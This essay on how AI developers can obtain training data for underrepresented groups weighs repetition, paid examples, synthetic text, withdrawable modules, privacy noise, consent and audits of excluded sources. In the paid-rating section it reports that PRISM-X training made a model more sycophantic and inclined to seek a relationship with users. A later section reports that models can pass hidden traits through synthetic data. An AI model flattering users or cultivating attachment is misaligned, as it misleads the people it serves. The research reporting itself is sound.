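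In pretraining, giving a source extra weight usually means repeating it, which helps only up to a point. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 small models on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text. Repeating the scarce text was useful up to 15 to 20 times before the models began to memorize it, and larger models reached that point sooner. A forum with 10 million tokens, repeated 20 times in a training run of a trillion tokens, would still supply only 0.02 percent of the text. The limit also depends on the kind of text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that repeating mathematical text did fairly little harm, while results on Wikipedia text got sharply worse after two repetitions.

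Reweighting requires few resources, but it can move errors from one group to another. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu and Hernandez (2026) tested it on 3,000 simulated datasets for predicting an uncommon event. The predictions became more equal between two groups, partly because the model missed more cases in the group where the event was more common. These models were simple classifiers, not chatbots, but reweighting a language model's data also involves a tradeoff, because the training run has a fixed length and more nursing text leaves less room for other text.

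### Buying for coverage

A developer buying text can look for kinds it lacks instead of the largest archive. Suppose it already has 10,000 articles by doctors and 10 by nurses, and the same money would buy either 1,000 more by doctors or 200 more by nurses. Buying the doctors' articles would give it only 10 percent more of that kind, while buying the nurses' articles would give it 21 times as many, so it would no longer have to repeat the same ten. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) describes earlier work by Rolf and colleagues that treats each group's share of a dataset as a choice separate from the total size.

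Experiments by Sedova and colleagues support buying fresh text over repeating old text, even if the new text is somewhat worse. Their model's prediction error fell to 2.33 when they trained on a set drawn from the top 10 percent of web documents by quality, but only to 2.80 when they repeated the top 1 percent many more times. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), however, found that German models did better after 3.6 passes over a dense, high-quality subset than after one pass over more varied text. Both findings could be right, since the dense subset held 28 billion tokens and needed little repetition. But the German models' benchmark scores wouldn't show whose writing the subset left out, so they are a poor guide for a developer trying to reach a missing group.

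No study seems to have tested whether buying data for coverage improves a chatbot's behavior. The main difficulty is finding and negotiating with many small owners, which collective licenses could make easier. Some owners may also refuse to sell.

When training text in one language is scarce, adding text from a language with more of it can help. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) found that adding English text improved models trained on limited Arabic text more than adjusting the training settings did. English text can teach a model grammar-like patterns and general facts, but not what people say only in Arabic.

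### Asking people for examples and judgments

A developer can also pay people to produce training data for this purpose, with their informed consent. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues did this in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), paying 1,500 people from 75 countries £9 an hour to talk with 21 models, often about values or controversial subjects, and to rate the answers.

PRISM then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, the US sample as a whole was more satisfied than when 100 representative Americans chose, but the non-white participants were worse off. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have chosen the all-white group and missed the effect on non-white participants. No single model would have satisfied everyone, since even the most popular one had only a 45 percent chance of being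 an American participant's first choice among the models on offer. PRISM's sample included only English speakers and leaned toward white, Western and educated people.

Even well-chosen raters can't express a preference that none of the candidate answers reflects. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a loss and wants an answer that mentions her faith. If all four candidate answers are secular, her choice can't reveal that preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) showed how common this problem is. The study surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about answers that expressed different values, and compared their choices with the answers of 21 models. The models' English answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

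When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average. Asking for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent. Models trained on choices between these more varied answers could learn values that they had failed to learn from answers written independently. GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and scored the results, so the test shows what models can learn from such choices but did not measure whether people were happier.

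Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The pay was $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, so this kind of data is expensive.

With a one-line instruction, the models gave the traditional answers, so they could already produce them but rarely did without it. Comparisons of this kind can make such answers more common, but they can't teach a model a way of speaking that was absent from its training data.

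Nurses who judge drafts would face the same limit. If a model writes four messages to the doctor and all are too deferential, a nurse can only pick the least bad one. The developer should have nurses write their own messages before seeing any drafts. At $60 an hour and half an hour per exchange, 1,000 examples would cost $30,000, which is within the range that failed startups get for their archives. The nurses would know what they were contributing to. But they might write what they wish they had said, which would make the examples less useful for learning how often nurses really speak up.

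Paying a varied group of people to rate models does not prevent sycophancy. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back two years later to try new models blind. Participants preferred a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings to the generic version, and tailoring the model to each person added little. But the training also made the model more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People had rewarded these traits in the short term, as they did with thumbs-up clicks on GPT-4o. For professional advice, a developer could ask experts to judge answers after the outcome is known.

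### Text written by another model

Synthetic text is cheaper than paid examples, and it can work, as Tice and colleagues showed with stories about well-behaved AI systems. How well it works depends on what the writing model starts from.

Rewriting a real text gives a model a source to follow. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewriting a small collection helped models learn more from it, although the gains eventually stopped growing as the rewriting model became more capable. A developer with permission to use 100 nurses' accounts could have a model retell each one in several ways, which would probably be better than training repeatedly on the originals.

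The strongest model may not produce the best synthetic training data. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) trained a very small Qwen model on text from several models. The model learned most from text it had generated itself, and next most from the text of a larger model of the same generation. The result comes from tiny models, but it suggests that developers should test a synthetic source on the model they intend to train.

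Models are much less reliable when they invent people's opinions. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and found that the models misportrayed groups and made their members too alike. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found a similar loss of variety when it compared models' answers with a 2020 survey of American voters. A model asked to answer as a member of a group tends to give the group's most typical view. If it writes 1,000 posts in the voice of deaf people, the posts may differ in wording but repeat a few familiar opinions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained on such text can exaggerate the biases of the model that wrote it, and each further round of training makes this worse.

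Even a small sample of real people seems hard to replace. *Synthetic social data* (2025) argues that small, unrepresentative human samples were often more accurate than generated data. When Kirk and colleagues repeated their 2026 experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, the simulation ranked the models in roughly the right order but predicted individual participants' preferences poorly.

Developers won't catch every problem by reading the synthetic text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Cloud and colleagues in which models picked up traits from training data that seemed unrelated to those traits. A model that writes training data may therefore pass on values that its developer never notices.

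Synthetic text can also hide the absence of consent. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) describes two dangers. The first is "diversity-washing", which means making a dataset look representative by generating data for the groups it lacks. A developer could include thousands of texts in a Māori voice without a single Māori contributor. The second is that developers can circumvent consent, since the link to the original data's owners is lost.

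### Modules that owners can withdraw

If the hospital can't share its messages, the developer can send it a model to train on them. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model designed for this. It consists of modules called experts and a router that decides which experts process each token. The developer first trains a public model and gives each data owner a copy. The owner freezes the public part, trains a new expert beside it on the private data, and returns only that expert. Since every owner trains against the same frozen model, the experts work together even though nobody has combined the data. If an owner later withdraws, the developer deletes that owner's expert.

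The researchers trained a public model with 7 billion parameters and added seven modules, including ones for news, academic papers and Reddit posts. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of about 24 percent, although the paper's abstract reports 41 percent. Tests of mathematics and programming account for about half of the gain. In a smaller comparison with four datasets, the modular model scored 47.8. An ordinary model trained on all the same data with about twice the computing power scored 51.5, so keeping the data apart lowers the score. The "private" data was public or previously public text, so the experiment didn't include any real hospital's records.

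A module can also reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 mathematical documents and recovered close copies from 0.7 percent of them, compared with 0.1 percent for a model that had never seen the data. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that FlexOlmo's router also shares an average computed from the owner's private documents. An average over ten interviews reveals more about each one than an average over a million, so the risk is greater for small archives.

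Small owners also have less data to train on. Each FlexOlmo module was trained on 50 billion tokens, while Te Hiku's 1,000-hour archive, transcribed at 150 words a minute, would come to about 12 million. *FlexMoRE* (2026), from a Danish project, makes participation more practical by replacing most full-size modules with much smaller ones. Its best version does better than a model with full-size modules while using less than a third of the parameters, according to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026). The Danish project aims for hospitals and public bodies to contribute to Danish models without sharing their data, which is close to what the nurses' hospital would need.

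Withdrawing data by deleting the module trained on it removes the data's influence from that model, but not from copies that other people have downloaded or from synthetic text the model has already generated.

### Federated training and privacy noise

Federated training is an older way to train a model on data without moving the data. For example, a developer sends the same model to many hospitals, and each trains it briefly on its own records and returns the changes. The developer averages these changes, sends out the new version, and repeats the process many times. Shi and colleagues explain that few developers train language models this way because coordinating the rounds is expensive and the results are worse. The returned changes can also leak private information, and a hospital can't easily withdraw once its changes have been averaged with the others.

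Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single example. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let A be any set of models that training might produce. Training satisfies the definition if

```
P(training on D gives a model in A)
    ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in A) + δ
```

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small probability that the guarantee fails. The usual method limits how much each example can change the model at each training step, then adds random noise.

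*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with one billion parameters that was fully trained this way, with ε at most 2. Adding or removing one passage of 1,024 tokens could therefore change the chance of any outcome by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from δ. The researchers found no memorized text in a test of about a million samples. But the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11 percent on a trivia test, compared with 40 percent for a similar model without the protection. The guarantee covers one passage at a time, so it is weaker for a person who wrote many of them.

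Privacy noise tends to reduce accuracy more for small groups. Suppose 990 examples push the model in one direction and 10 examples from a minority push a different part of it, each with a strength of at most 1. If the noise has a typical size of 20, the majority's combined push can be up to about 50 times as large as the noise, while the minority's can be at most half as large. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found this pattern in real classifiers. A system that guessed gender from photographs was already less accurate for Black faces, and privacy noise widened the gap.

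The extra accuracy that minority groups lose to privacy noise varies. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits fell by 7 points for well-represented digits and 68 points for a rare one, but two datasets about people showed no consistent extra loss for the minority. Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022) found in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* that noise widened the gaps between groups in ordinary training but narrowed them when the training method protected the worst-served group. A developer that adds noise should therefore also use a training method that protects that group.

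Rare facts are harder to learn from data protected by noise. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, taught invented facts to GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Without noise, it learned a fact that appeared once in each pass over the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. Strong privacy would protect a patient in the hospital's records but could stop the model from learning an uncommon drug reaction that only a few nurses had described. Noise is better suited to habits that appear in thousands of messages, such as stating both doses before asking a question.

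### Consent, access and payment

The best text for a developer's purpose may still belong to someone who has refused permission. People who regard consent as a condition of legitimacy think the developer should not use it. In their view, a company that wants its model to speak about a community, or to advise it, needs the community's willing participation, and good results don't make up for not having asked. Kirk and colleagues note in the PRISM paper that people whose web pages end up in training data take part involuntarily. But requiring every writer's informed consent would rule out most of the web, including text whose authors would be glad to help.

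Others see broad access as a public good. A model can learn from a medical article without using it up, and the knowledge may help patients who could never have read the journal. The two American rulings on fair use support this position, but they cover only copyright law and leave open what developers owe to a community. Open data also brings the most benefit to companies that can afford to train on it, as Te Hiku argues. The case for broad access is stronger when what developers make from the data is also public. PRISM and Community Alignment are open datasets made by paid contributors, so alignment data can be a public good without overriding anyone's objections.

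A third position is that the wrong is profiting from unpaid work, and that payment corrects it. This fits a freelance journalist who loses income to a chatbot. It fits less well when the money goes to a platform instead of the people who wrote the text, as in most of the deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that the people who give feedback to AI models rarely share in the profits. And payment doesn't resolve objections that aren't about money, such as that of an elder who doesn't want a company to have her family's genealogy.

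### Whether overriding refusals would help minorities

One decision can remove most of a small group's text from training data, so a developer might argue that it should ignore refusals for the group's sake. A Māori teenager who had no say in Te Hiku's refusal is still disadvantaged by it. The person who refused may not even belong to the group, as when a forum's owner blocks crawlers to sell a license.

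The argument assumes that training on the refused text would make models treat the group better, but there is little evidence of that. Fan and colleagues tested what a model learns from refused text, but not how it then treats people. More text in a group's dialect can also reinforce stereotypes, as Deas and colleagues warned. Better recognition of a language can make its speakers easier to monitor, and a company that took the recordings without permission would not be bound by Te Hiku's ban on surveillance.

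It also assumes that the group has no better way to be included, but Te Hiku built its own speech recognition. A community can also write examples or train a module that it can later remove. If a developer takes the text anyway, the community loses its main way to bargain for such terms.

The reply about control is weaker where members had no control to lose. If the owner of a forum where people who stutter write refuses to allow training, overriding that refusal takes no control from the members, because nobody consulted them about it. But overriding the owner still leaves the members without a say, so it is better to invite them to contribute directly. This is slower and will miss some of them, so honoring refusals does have a downside for people whom models now serve badly.

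### Checks that would reveal a skew

A developer can't correct a loss it hasn't noticed, so it should keep a record of the sources it excluded. For each one, the record should give the date, the language, the subject, the estimated amount of text and the reason, such as a refusal, a filter or a failed negotiation. It should also state who set the refusal, if known. The developer doesn't need to keep the text itself. With invented numbers, a summary might look like this:

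| Kind of source | Tokens found | Tokens excluded | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops and companies | 590 million | 12 million | 2% |
| News | 400 million | 100 million | 25% |
| Patients' forums | 10 million | 8 million | 80% |
| All sources | 1,000 million | 120 million | 12% |

The 12 percent total doesn't show that most of what patients wrote was lost. The record also provides the probabilities of staying in the dataset that are needed for reweighting. A crawler that obeys robots.txt can't measure pages it never visited, so some of the amounts would have to come from older crawls or the pages' owners.

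To find out whether an exclusion matters, the developer can train one model with the data and one without it, as Fan and colleagues did, and repeat each run to rule out chance. The developer would also need the owner's permission for the test, as the Norwegian researchers had from publishers. Testing a modular model with and without one module takes less compute. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. Removing a module also makes the model smaller, so the comparison isn't perfect.

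The developer then has to report results separately for each group and profession. If nursing questions make up 5 percent of a test and the score on them falls from 80 to 50 percent, the overall score drops by only 1.5 points. Each group also needs enough questions. At around 50 percent accuracy, a score based on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 2,500 questions.

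Models should be tested in more than one way, because the results can differ. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) found that VaultGemma looked less biased than ordinary models when measured by the probabilities it assigned to sentences, but not reliably so when it wrote text or answered questions. People from the group or profession concerned should judge a model's conduct, since simulated judges predict individual judgments badly.

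These judges can also help the developer choose a remedy. Suppose nurses rate the model's messages to doctors poorly. The developer can ask the model for several ways to raise the same doubt. If one of them is what a good nurse would write, the model can already produce such a message, and paid comparisons could teach it to do so by default. If none is, the developer needs new examples from nurses.
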